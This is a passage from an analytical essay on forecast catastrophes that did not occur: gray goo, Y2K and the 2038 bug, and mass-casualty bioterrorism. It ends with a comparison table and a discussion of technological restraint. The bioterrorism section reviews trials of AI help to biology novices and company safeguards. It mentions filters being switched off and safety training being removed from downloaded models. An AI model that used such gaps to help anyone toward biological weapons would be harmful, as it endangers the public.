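Drexler welcomed this as the first competent review in 20 years. It contradicts Smalley's claim of impossibility, but the committee did not endorse Drexler's proposal, since it declined to predict whether the proposal would work. The comparison with Tsiolkovsky is flattering because rockets did work, but the committee also mentioned space elevators, which nobody has built.

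By then the American government was spending billions of dollars on nanotechnology, but almost none of it went to assemblers. Drexler had popularized the word, but by 2000 it covered coatings, particles, transistors and much else that researchers were already working on. Drexler recalls that the founders of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the main federal programme, made sure to "spend not one dime" on molecular manufacturing. In his account, researchers could produce neither the promised benefits nor the feared replicators, and gray goo embarrassed them, so they dismissed the whole idea. The New Atlantis reported in 2004 that an industry lobbyist was deriding Drexler's "fantasies" while politicians still thought they were funding them.

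### Impossible, very hard or neglected

Self-replicating molecular machines are possible, because bacteria are such machines. But it might be impossible to make a dry, diamond-like machine that copies itself. In *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, Szabo gives a better reason to think so than Smalley's argument about fingers. A replicator must be able to make all of its parts, including the parts that make other parts. If a designer adds a tool to make one difficult component, the replicator must also make the components of that tool. There may be no design of manageable size that can make everything it contains. Nobody has proved this, and cells already solve the problem using a different chemistry.

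Neglect seems to be only part of the reason no one built an assembler. Funders did shun the idea, and more money might well have produced better experiments. But the American programme did not control researchers in Japan, Europe or China, and Zyvex, whose wealthy founder wanted an assembler, ended up selling microscope tools and materials. Drexler's factory also would have produced little to sell during its development, whereas protein engineers could earn money from medicines and detergents long before they could build anything like an assembler. This made private investors wary whether or not the idea was sound.

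The machines are therefore most likely possible in some form but very hard to build, and the lack of funding has delayed them further. Progress in well-funded neighbouring fields supports this. In 2013 chemists in Manchester made a molecular machine that joined amino acids in a chosen order, as a ribosome does. It took about 12 hours to form each bond, whereas a ribosome forms up to about 20 a second. The 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to three pioneers of molecular machines, but their motors and shuttles cannot build copies of themselves.

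Protein design has moved much faster. Its pioneer David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and in 2025 Baker's group and its collaborators reported using AI to design working enzymes with structures unlike natural ones. Drexler had proposed engineered proteins as a first step towards assemblers, so this is progress along his route. But these proteins are still soft molecules that work in water, and cells have to make them. Engineers have also got better at placing single atoms. In 2025 an Australian company described an 11-qubit quantum processor made from phosphorus atoms positioned in silicon using a microscope tip. As of late 2026 nobody has announced a general-purpose assembler, or any non-living machine that can gather its own materials outdoors and copy itself.

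### Verdict

Nobody could build self-replicating nanomachines, so gray goo did not happen. Regulation played no part, since no government adopted the moratorium that the ETC Group wanted and the voluntary guidelines applied to devices that did not exist. Even without Joy's essay and the campaigns that followed, nobody would have built an assembler by 2026.

If the field had been generously funded since the 1990s, researchers would probably know how long Smalley's list of reactions is, and they might have a crude machine that builds small structures by positioning molecules. They would probably not have a replicator, since even the fields that were well funded are still far from building one. If the chemistry had turned out to be easy, gray goo would still have been an unlikely accident, because a useful factory doesn't need to gather its own materials from the environment, and designing a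 machine that could digest almost anything would take years of deliberate work. Those reasons don't rule out a deliberate attack. Waste heat would have slowed some kinds of replicator enough for people to respond, but perhaps not the airborne kind.

This leaves the warning's premise only partly tested. With recombinant DNA, scientists ran the experiments they had feared, and the bacteria proved harmless. Nobody has been able to run the equivalent experiments with assemblers. The 40 years without gray goo therefore show that assemblers are hard to build, but give very little evidence of what they would do.

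Fear of gray goo may still have helped delay the technology that might have caused it, if Drexler is right about why officials avoided the subject. But officials avoided the subject because they found it embarrassing, and most thought the danger was nonsense.

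## The year 2000 computer problem

The fault behind Y2K was already in computers all over the world, whereas nobody could build the machines that gray goo required. In the 1960s storage was expensive, so programmers wrote 1965 as 65. They expected other people to replace their programs long before 2000, but often nobody did.

A program that calculates ages subtracts the year of birth from the current year. In 1999 it would calculate the age of someone born in 1965 as 99 − 65 = 34. In 2000 an unrepaired program would get 00 − 65 = −65. It might stop because no age can be negative, or drop the minus sign and treat a 35-year-old as a pensioner. Sorting by date also went wrong, because 00 comes before 99. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) mentions an automated radio station in New Zealand that kept replaying the 11 p.m. news from New Year's Eve because its computer treated that bulletin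 as the latest.

### Why nobody knew the extent

Programmers could at least read their software, though a large company might have millions of lines of it. Embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts, pumps and medical devices, were harder to check. Many kept the date only to measure elapsed time, by subtracting one clock reading from another. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), a Commerce Department study, explained that such a device might fail if it was running at midnight, because the interval would look enormous or negative. It might work perfectly if it was switched off then.

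The world's equipment contained some 50 billion microchips, according to The New York Review of Books. In late 1998 and early 1999, specialists expected 2–3% of embedded chips to fail, or at least a billion. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested a failure rate of 0.001%, or about half a million chips, according to the final report of the US Senate's special committee on Y2K (2000). The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates and about three had a fault.

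Links between systems added to the uncertainty. A bank that had repaired its own computers could still receive incorrect dates from one that had not, and a factory whose own systems worked would still stop if its suppliers did. But links also gave people alternatives, so a shopper whose credit card failed could use another card or pay cash.

### What people forecast

The most extreme forecasts came from people such as Gary North, a Christian fundamentalist writer who expected society to collapse. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a coordinating body set up under the United Nations, reported that some organisations thought electricity might fail across whole countries in the northern winter. Edward Yardeni, an economist at Deutsche Bank, warned the Senate of severe economic damage, and the London analyst Nick Gogerty expected the damage to reach $1.1 trillion worldwide, Computerworld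 reported. Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said in June 1998 that he did not know whether Y2K would be "a bump in the road" or cause a major worldwide recession (quoted in FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*).

Some of these warnings were conditional, as Kennedy's had been. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American government's work, recalled in 2000 that experts had convinced him two years earlier that "the world as we knew it would end" if nobody did anything more.

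Forecasts became less alarming as the repair work progressed. In August 1999 the consultancy Gartner, which had warned about the problem for years, expected the public to notice very little. In October American intelligence analysts predicted no major effect on the world economy, though they thought Russia was at unusual risk. Brown and Campbell concluded in November that any effect on American growth would be brief. These late forecasts were about right on the United States and too pessimistic about Russia.

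### The repair

Companies started by listing their equipment and software, which many had never done. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. Thomas once spoke to 60 IT directors from one large British group and found that none was confident they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors.

The most thorough repair was date expansion, which meant changing two-digit years to four digits, such as 65 to 1965, in every program and file. It was expensive because all the systems that exchanged dates had to change together. A cheaper method, called "windowing", kept the two digits and added a rule for interpreting them. For example, a program might read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. It could then correctly calculate that someone born in 1965 turned 35 in 2000. But connected systems had to use the same window, and every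 window eventually produces wrong dates, as this one would when the program read 2020 as 1920.

Testing took up to half the money, because a repair could introduce new faults. Some experts estimated that 5–10% of software still had defects after programmers had repaired and thoroughly checked it. The most direct test was to set a system's clock forward and watch what happened. In 1997 Chrysler did this at a car plant in Michigan. The security system shut down, so no one could get in or out, and the time clocks used to calculate workers' pay stopped working.

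Organisations also prepared for failures caused by faults they had not found. They wrote manual procedures, built up stocks and kept extra staff on duty. Japan planned to have 100,000 computer specialists on call on New Year's Eve.

Brown and Campbell estimated that the problem cost the United States about $100 billion, or $365 per resident, but were confident only that the cost was between $50 billion and $150 billion. Gartner's estimate was as high as $225 billion. Most worldwide estimates are between $300 billion and $500 billion, but Thomas concedes that the evidence for them is poor. They are also hard to interpret, because some companies used the deadline to buy new systems that they would have needed within a few years anyway.

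### What failed anyway

Hundreds of systems failed in January 2000, mostly in small ways. A customer of a New York video shop got a bill for $91,250, the price of renting a film for 100 years. A bank's fault delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day, and three dialysis machines stopped in Egyptian hospitals. Thomas's list includes 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns, but the Senate committee recorded only minor faults in non-safety systems at seven nuclear plants, which operators quickly fixed. The number of failures was probably higher than either list suggests. Thirty-two governments officially reported no failures, although reliable news services had reported some in those countries. Bennett said that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their failures, according to Deseret News.

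The most serious military failure hit the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites. *In One of Few Problems, Link to Spy Satellite Fails* (Myers, 2000) reported that a computer at one of its ground stations went down at midnight Greenwich Mean Time. For two to three hours the military could not process data from a group of satellites, and it permanently lost some of that data. John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, called the failure significant but its consequences insignificant, according to CBS News. A faulty Y2K repair caused the failure. Engineers had tested each part of the repair but never the whole system at once, because that would have meant shutting down a critical computer.

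An error at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, England, did far more harm. The hospital's software used a pregnant woman's age and a blood test to estimate her chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome. From 4 January 2000 it got the ages wrong, so the hospital told about 150 high-risk women that their risk was low. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reported that four of them gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome and two had late abortions. Staff had noticed odd results but assumed a different mix of women was coming for tests. The hospital did not find the error until 24 May.

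### The case that the money was wasted

Quiggin, who had publicly doubted the danger before 2000, based his argument mainly on places that had done little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K committee first met in February 1999. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year, but little went wrong there. Little went wrong in Eastern Europe either, where governments had more urgent problems. Many of America's 23 million small businesses had also not prepared, and few reported trouble. Quiggin concluded that most organisations should have waited and repaired whatever broke, a policy known as "fix on failure".

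Events in 1999 also gave grounds for doubt. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year months before January, and Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Quiggin knew of no critical system that had failed in 1999, so this ratio gave little reason to expect critical failures in 2000.

Quiggin attributed the overspending to incentives. A manager who spent too much could always credit the spending when nothing went wrong, while one who spent too little risked blame and, especially in the United States, a lawsuit the defendant would almost certainly lose. This would explain why the alarm was greatest in English-speaking countries, which rely more on such lawsuits.

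Thomas and other defenders reply that engineers found serious faults. The Rapier missiles that protected Britain from air attack would not have fired. The US Coast Guard found errors that would have made ships lose steering. In 1998 a Swedish utility set a nuclear reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000, and the computers shut the reactor down. That is a safe way to fail, but if several reactors had shut down at midnight on the same winter night, they could have caused serious power cuts.

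Two date faults before 2000, neither of them a catastrophe, weaken Quiggin's argument about earlier dates. Quiggin suggested that past leap years had caused no date faults worth reporting, but on 31 December 1996, the 366th day of that year, a leap-year error shut down an aluminium smelter and damaged its equipment. A second smelter with the same software avoided the damage because somebody warned its operators in time. In December 1999, a Y2K fault in card machines held up thousands of British shops for days.

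The two sides are closer than they sound. Quiggin always accepted that critical systems needed repair, and agreed in a later essay that fixing satellite navigation had been important. Thomas accepts that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat, and that some sellers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock. They still disagree about the money spent on everything else.

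### How much the comparison between countries settles

Italy did more to prepare than its reputation suggests. The International Y2K Cooperation Center published estimates of spending in 1999 and divided them by the number of telephone lines, a rough measure of how much each country depended on computers. The United States spent about $195 per line, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38. Italy spent about half as much per line as the United States, so its experience cannot show what would have happened to a country that spent nothing.

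Countries that started late also paid less for repairs. Repairing a line of code on a large business computer cost $1 to $2 in 1996. Analysts expected a shortage of programmers to push the price above $4, but automatic tools cut it to a few cents. For a company with 12 million lines, about as many as the American railway Union Pacific had, the bill would have fallen from at least $12 million to a few hundred thousand dollars. Late starters could also look up which kinds of equipment others had found to be safe. Software makers sold the same repaired products everywhere, and multinational companies fixed their foreign plants. Some organisations postponed the problem by setting their clocks back.

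Quiggin asked why Australia did not copy others if copying worked so well. It probably should have for some systems. But in 1997 nobody knew that repairs would become so cheap, and the countries and companies that developed the tools had nobody to copy.

Quiggin's objection to the argument about lower dependence on computers is stronger. Lower dependence may explain why very poor countries had little trouble, but Italy used computers widely, and countries with older machines should have had more faulty code.

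The comparison is therefore good evidence that much of the late spending on small firms and unimportant systems achieved little. It cannot show what would have happened if nobody had made repairs, because every country that did little benefited from those that did a lot. The tests with clocks set forward are better evidence on that question, since they showed directly what an unrepaired system would do. The record of those tests is biased, though, because people remember the reactor that shut down and forget the many machines that carried on working, and nobody has done a thorough study that counts both. The Senate committee judged the spending justified, but it had spent nearly two years urging organisations to prepare.

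Fix on failure also works only if someone notices the failure. A shopkeeper sees at once that a till has stopped, and can restart it. In Sheffield the software kept producing plausible numbers for months, and some of the harm was permanent by the time anyone corrected them.

### The 2038 problem

A similar fault is due on 19 January 2038. Many computers store the time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. Older systems keep that number in 32 binary digits, one of which shows whether it is positive or negative, so the largest value they can hold is 2<sup>31</sup> − 1, or 2,147,483,647. One second after reaching that value, the count becomes a large negative number, which the computer reads as a date in December 1901. As with Y2K, programs that work with future dates reach the limit early. A program that calculated the date of the final payment on a 30-year mortgage could have reached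 it in 2008.

The repair is to store the time in 64 bits, which is enough for about 290 billion years, and most modern computers already do this. The Senate committee expected few problems in 2038 because the fault affects particular systems and Y2K had made people aware of it. The committee is probably right about ordinary computers, but old embedded devices are more of a concern because their owners may not know they have them and may be unable to update them. One embedded-systems programmer who commented on Quiggin's later essay was already converting 32-bit equipment.

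### Verdict

The repairs prevented real failures, but civilisation would have survived without them. If nobody had fixed anything, many payroll, pension, billing and card systems would have failed or produced wrong results within weeks of each other, while every organisation competed for the same programmers. Some factories and power stations would probably have shut down, and errors in hospitals and transport might well have killed people. The failures could have caused a recession. Most of the damage could still have been repaired within weeks or months.

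The most extreme forecasts were based on false assumptions. Very few embedded chips depended on the date, and those that failed tests often recorded a wrong date in a log rather than causing a loss of power. Networks also had more spare capacity and manual controls than people had feared. A long collapse of the electricity grid was therefore unlikely even without repairs.

If organisations had repaired only their critical systems and waited for the rest to fail, they could have saved tens of billions of dollars, and the public would probably have noticed little difference. There would have been more errors like Sheffield's, though, and nobody could have predicted where. Luck played a small part. The new year fell on a Saturday, which gave most offices two days to recover, and when visibility sensors at British airports shut down at 4 a.m., the weather was fine and nobody was flying.

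The warnings helped prevent the failures they predicted by prompting repairs to a real fault. Some of the later scorn is explained by the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention makes the original danger look exaggerated. But Y2K was an unusually easy hazard to remove. Engineers knew the cause and the date, and they could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward. It is far less clear that they can find faults in advanced AI beforehand.

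## Forecasts of mass-casualty bioterrorism

Terrorism is much harder to forecast than the year 2000 fault because it depends on what a few people decide to do and whether they can do it. Even so, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior public figures and political scientists once predicted a "mass casualty event" within five or ten years. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar published a survey in which experts put the risk of an attack with a weapon of mass destruction as high as 70% over ten years.

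Two later forecasts had clear deadlines. An American commission made one in 2008, and the astronomer Martin Rees bet on the other in 2017.

### The 2008 commission

Congress created the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent, to recommend ways of keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. In a report card for President Obama, the commission (2010) later restated its forecast that unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency", terrorists would more likely than not use such a weapon somewhere by the end of 2013. It also repeated that the weapon would more likely be biological than nuclear.

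News organisations around the world repeated the prediction. Henry Sokolski, a member of the commission, criticised it, according to the Arms Control Association. The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* argued that in more than 100 pages the commission never explained how it had reached "more likely than not", beyond saying that it had talked to many experts.

By the end of 2013, no terrorist had caused mass casualties with such a weapon. The commission set no minimum number of casualties in its forecast, so read literally, the forecast might cover the poisoned letters that two Americans separately mailed to Obama that year. The letters killed nobody, and the commission clearly meant a much worse attack.

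It is hard to believe that the commission's warning worked, because in January 2010 the commission itself gave the American government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. The commission could still have said that the warning had worked, since the forecast was conditional.

A forecast of slightly better than even odds should fail nearly half the time, so one failure is weak evidence against it. The years since then are stronger evidence. Islamic State used chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria but killed few people with them, and nobody has carried out a mass-casualty biological attack. If the risk of a mass-casualty attack had stayed at 50% every five years, the chance of no such attack between the end of 2008 and the end of 2026 would be 0.5<sup>3.6</sup>, or about 8%.

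### Rees's bet and Covid-19

Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, bet Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, that one case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. UnHerd put the stake at $400 and reported that the bet was still unsettled after the deadline. The terms, reproduced in Ostertag's *All We Have Is Each Other*, define bioerror as an accident with the same effect as a terror attack.

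Covid-19 killed 1.8 million people in 2020, well over the bet's threshold of one million, according to figures in The Star's *The next global disaster is on its way, and we aren’t ready* (2021). The commentary declared Rees the winner, but this was premature because the death toll doesn't show how the outbreak began. Rees won if the virus escaped from a laboratory, and Pinker won if it reached people from animals without any help from researchers. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, expected Rees to have to pay but thought this would probably be the wrong result.

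The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. In 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization leaned towards an animal source, but said that China had not shared the information needed to rule out a laboratory leak. The CIA favoured a laboratory origin, with low confidence.

Knowing whether the virus leaked from a lab would settle the bet but would reveal very little about terrorism, because an accidental release requires neither a wish to kill nor the skill to make a weapon. Proof of a leak would be a strong reason to worry about accidents in genetic research. But there is no good evidence that terrorists caused the pandemic, so the bioterror half of Rees's forecast failed whether or not there was a leak.

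### What attackers have managed

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive known biological weapons programme of any terrorist group. It is better known for releasing the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, which killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. CNAS's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) reports the results of a long investigation led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. His team interviewed important members of the cult, including some on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

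Aum had plenty of money and some trained scientists. It also operated freely for years because the Japanese police were reluctant to investigate a religious organisation. It attempted several biological attacks from 1990 onwards and, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody with them.

The same people in the cult, with the same money and wish to kill, succeeded with a chemical weapon but failed with biological ones. Danzig thought the difference was practical skill. A trained chemist can follow a recipe, he said, but "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011)). He was not very reassured by Aum's failure, and his team compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty.

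In the autumn of 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove the FBI's conclusion. If the FBI was right, the attacker's career had given him skills that hardly any terrorist has, but he did not use them to kill as many people as possible.

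In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon made 751 people ill to keep voters at home during a local election. Nobody died, but it was the largest biological attack in American history by number of victims.

### Scarce skill and scarce motive

The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has made the fullest case that skill is the main obstacle. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) argues that developing biological weapons is slow, difficult and expensive, and rarely achieves what its sponsors expect, however much they spend. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that it is hard to get from written instructions and people learn it by working alongside someone who has it. In an interview for George Mason University (2024), she added that even thorough knowledge of civilian biology does not readily turn into weapons expertise.

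Several of her cases are government programmes to build weapons that an army could store and use reliably. A terrorist might settle for much less, so these cases may overstate the difficulties a small group would face. Aum is better evidence of those difficulties, but it is only one group.

The other explanation is that very few people want to cause an epidemic. Most terrorists have political aims and need supporters, and a spreading disease might kill those supporters too. Guns and bombs are easier to get and more predictable. If many people wanted to kill as many strangers as they could, there would be far more attacks with ordinary weapons. But some groups have had the motive, including Aum and al-Qaeda, which had started a biological programme in Afghanistan before the American invasion of 2001 disrupted it.

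The two explanations work together, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose that one person in ten million would start a deadly epidemic if they could. That is 800 people in a world of 8 billion. If one in 10,000 of them had the skill, the expected number of capable attackers would be 0.08. If better tools gave the skill to one in 100, the expected number would be eight, even though no more people wanted to attack. This calculation assumes that skill and intent are independent, but people with years of scientific training may be unusually unlikely to want mass murder. If so, tools that replace the training would weaken that protection too.

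### Whether AI models help novices

The largest laboratory test so far took place in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted harmless tasks that required some of the same skills as more dangerous work.

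Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. People with AI got further through most tasks, and an analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

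The result surprised most experts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict it. Their median guess was that 27% of the AI group would succeed, and the virologists guessed 40%. Respondents also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, deliberate or accidental, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. After learning the result, they lowered their median estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without.

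AI helped much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The models often did even better alone, so the novices were not getting all the help they could have.

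A later analysis of the laboratory trial casts doubt on one way of reconciling the two studies, which is that AI can explain what to do but cannot supply the practical skill to do it. That explanation fits Ouagrham-Gormley's argument, but *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. In one task, 56 people in the AI group had seemed to reach the practical stage with a workable plan, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. Only 29 of them actually had a workable plan, which raises the success rate for people with such a plan to 41%. The models of 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

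The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 gave novices little practical help, but it is already out of date and tested only novices. In a post for the evaluation group METR (2026), a researcher who helped run the trial writes that it lowered several people's estimates of the risk, but that much harder studies are needed to learn whether AI helps teams of experts. Anthropic has run a smaller test with experts, using a written planning exercise. Biologists with doctorates who used its Claude Mythos Preview model scored 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, although reviewers judged none of the plans fully workable.

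### The companies' safeguards

AI companies added safeguards before they had proof that their models were dangerous. Anthropic described its stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, as a precaution. OpenAI took similar precautions with GPT-5 that August, though it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), Google's models had still not reached the company's critical threshold in July 2026, and a Google DeepMind executive said the company would not launch a model that reached it unless suitable protections were in place.

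Anthropic has since become more worried. It writes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that its Fable 5 model could give a malicious user significant help that is not available anywhere else. It therefore launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. A smaller AI system, called a classifier, checks each request and sends anything suspicious to a less capable model. These restrictions frustrated many people with innocent questions, so in August 2026 Anthropic narrowed what the classifier catches, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85%. The classifier still stops professional research in fields such as virology, and only vetted organisations can use the company's most capable biology models.

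In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases of researchers using Claude for work that might have helped someone develop biological weapons, and said it had banned their accounts, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Such research often has legitimate uses, so the bans do not prove that anyone was building a weapon.

The safeguards depend on the companies that run them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one large gap. It also reports that Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from models that could "significantly help" an attacker to models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may meet the first description but not the second. Companies also can't filter requests to models that people have downloaded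 to their own computers, and those people can remove the models' safety training.

### Verdict

Terrorists have not caused mass casualties with a disease because few tried, and those who did lacked the skill. The danger was real, since natural epidemics have killed millions. If biological weapons had been as easy to make as chemical ones, Aum Shinrikyo would probably have killed many people with them in the early 1990s. If far more groups had shared Aum's aims but had no more skill, there would have been many more failed attempts and quite possibly a serious attack.

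Restraint contributed less. A 1972 treaty bans biological weapons, and the United States tightened its controls on dangerous germs after the anthrax letters. These measures may have deterred some people, but Aum failed even though the police barely interfered. The role of luck is harder to judge because there have been so few attempts. A group like Aum with one or two better biologists might have succeeded.

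The warnings probably did not prevent the attacks they predicted. Governments spent billions of dollars on vaccines and detectors, which might have limited the harm from an attack but do not explain why nobody mounted a large one.

The failed attempts of the 1990s show how hard the work was for people who had to learn it from books and from each other. They are much weaker evidence about what a similar group could do with an AI model that corrects its mistakes. If the necessary skill becomes less scarce, the risk can rise even if no more people want to try.

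## What the record adds up to

No single explanation accounts for most of the eight cases. Nuclear weapons have two rows in the table because their slow spread and the absence of nuclear war have different causes.

| Predicted catastrophe | Main cause of its absence | Contributing causes | Confidence in the main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb or collider destroys the Earth | False premise | None | Very high, slightly lower for strangelets |
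| Dozens of nuclear-armed states | Restraint, including pressure from the superpowers, and a partly false premise | Technical barriers in a few countries | Moderate |
| Nuclear war | Unclear, probably deterrence and luck | Restraint, remediation | Low |
| Supersonic airliners destroy ozone | Commercial failure | Limits on sonic booms, a partly false premise | High |
| CFCs destroy ozone | Restraint | Affordable substitutes, luck | High |
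| Recombinant DNA causes epidemics | False premise | Luck in the choice of bacterium | Very high |
| Self-replicating nanomachines | Technical barrier | Little funding, nothing to sell along the way | High |
| Y2K failures | Remediation | A partly false premise, a little luck | High for ordinary failures; a collapse was unlikely anyway |
| Mass-casualty bioterrorism | Technical barrier | Few people with the motive, some restraint, perhaps luck | Moderate |

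Confidence is highest where somebody could test the mechanism of harm, as NIH's scientists did by feeding altered bacteria to mice, and lowest where the outcome depended on the choices of governments or terrorists. Deterrence and lack of motive, both in the table, fit none of the six explanations. They matter only when the harm needs an attacker, while the six explanations work better for accidents and side effects.

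Warnings clearly helped prevent the predicted harm in two of the eight cases, CFCs and Y2K, and contributed in a third, the spread of nuclear weapons. The cases cover a deliberately wide range of causes, so three in eight is not an estimate of how often warnings work.

### Which causes last

Only three of the eight dangers are over. Air cannot sustain a nuclear fire, an added gene does not turn a weak laboratory bacterium into one that causes epidemics, and the year 2000 date change has passed. In the other five cases the forecast failed, or has failed so far, but something like the predicted harm could still happen.

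The most lasting reason for a predicted catastrophe not happening has been that the prediction rested on a false premise, but each such finding applies only to what scientists examined. The tests on K-12, for example, can't be used to judge the risk from mirror bacteria. Technical barriers have weakened, slowly for nanomachines and faster for biology. Poor economics, due partly to the American ban on supersonic flight over land, kept supersonic fleets small for 50 years, but there is a proposal to end that ban.

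Restraint has needed continual effort, as the return of CFC-11 in China and the expiry of New START showed. Programmers' repairs to the Y2K bug lasted, but a similar date bug is due in 2038.

A failed forecast is therefore poor evidence that a danger has passed, unless people know why it failed and whether that reason still holds.

### Restraint and profit

Some form of restraint played a part in five of the eight cases: nuclear weapons, supersonic airliners, CFCs, recombinant DNA and biological weapons. In all of these except CFCs, nobody gave up much money. Governments banned supersonic flight over land, but airlines barely wanted the aircraft. Biologists paused their experiments before anyone was selling the products of gene splicing. Nuclear and biological weapons have no civilian market, and countries that went without nuclear weapons saved the cost of building them, although some gave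 up security they badly wanted.

None of the eight cases shows restraint holding for decades against a very profitable technology that had no substitute. CFCs come closest because they were a large business, but their profits were thin by the 1980s, and DuPont expected to earn more from substitutes once a ban forced customers to buy them.

*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by the research group AI Impacts, draws on studies of three technologies that people held back despite their apparent value. One is geoengineering, which would cool the planet, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. It might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of that amount, yet opposition from climate scientists and activists has blocked most research. The second is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect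 volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until regulators had already approved several vaccines. The third is nuclear power, which Italy banned and many other countries have made expensive.

These sums overstate the incentive, because nobody can charge the world for a cooler climate, and a drug company that finished a month earlier would not have sold many more doses. AI Impacts considers this the main reason to doubt that these are cases of people resisting a strong incentive.

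Nuclear power is the most promising of the three, because utilities sell the electricity and could keep some of the gains. AI Impacts estimates that replacing coal with nuclear power could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year, and that safety oversight has made American plants ten times as expensive to build. On this account, restraint caused the weak profits. Until about 1970, the cost of new plants fell by the same fraction each time the world's nuclear capacity doubled. Then regulation and protest slowed construction, and the industry missed the practice that would have made plants cheaper.

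Hansen and Tickner give a different account of the American case. In September 1974, utilities had 191 plants under construction, under review, on order or announced. Fourteen months later they had deferred 122 of them and cancelled nine, more than three years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Borrowing had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing much more slowly than expected. Both accounts are probably partly right, but the causes are hard to separate because the regulations and the financial trouble arrived together. Nuclear power is therefore another case in which restraint coincided with weak profit, so it is not a clear example of restraint overcoming a strong incentive.

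Geoengineering also shows how quickly an informal ban can weaken. Climate scientists treated research on it as taboo until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. Within two years, the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold.

### Scientists and companies that restrained themselves

Scientists and companies have sometimes taken the lead instead of governments. Loke, in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, looked for cases in which they limited a risky technology largely by themselves. After an hour or two of reading on each of 20 leads, Loke kept six that were well enough documented and somewhat similar to AI development. Leo Szilard's campaign to keep fission research from Germany and the Asilomar conference are already familiar. The others are attempts by biology journals to restrict dangerous publications, by synthetic biologists to agree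 on rules, by makers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers, and by nanotechnology companies to govern themselves.

Szilard's campaign and Asilomar were the most successful efforts. In both, the danger seemed close, the field was small enough for a few people to contact everyone who mattered, and eminent scientists and journals supported the effort. The nanotechnology effort failed, and Loke links the failure to how remote the risk seemed. Fear of regulation often helped too. The scientists at Asilomar wanted to keep outsiders from writing the rules, though Szilard doesn't seem to have had a similar motive.

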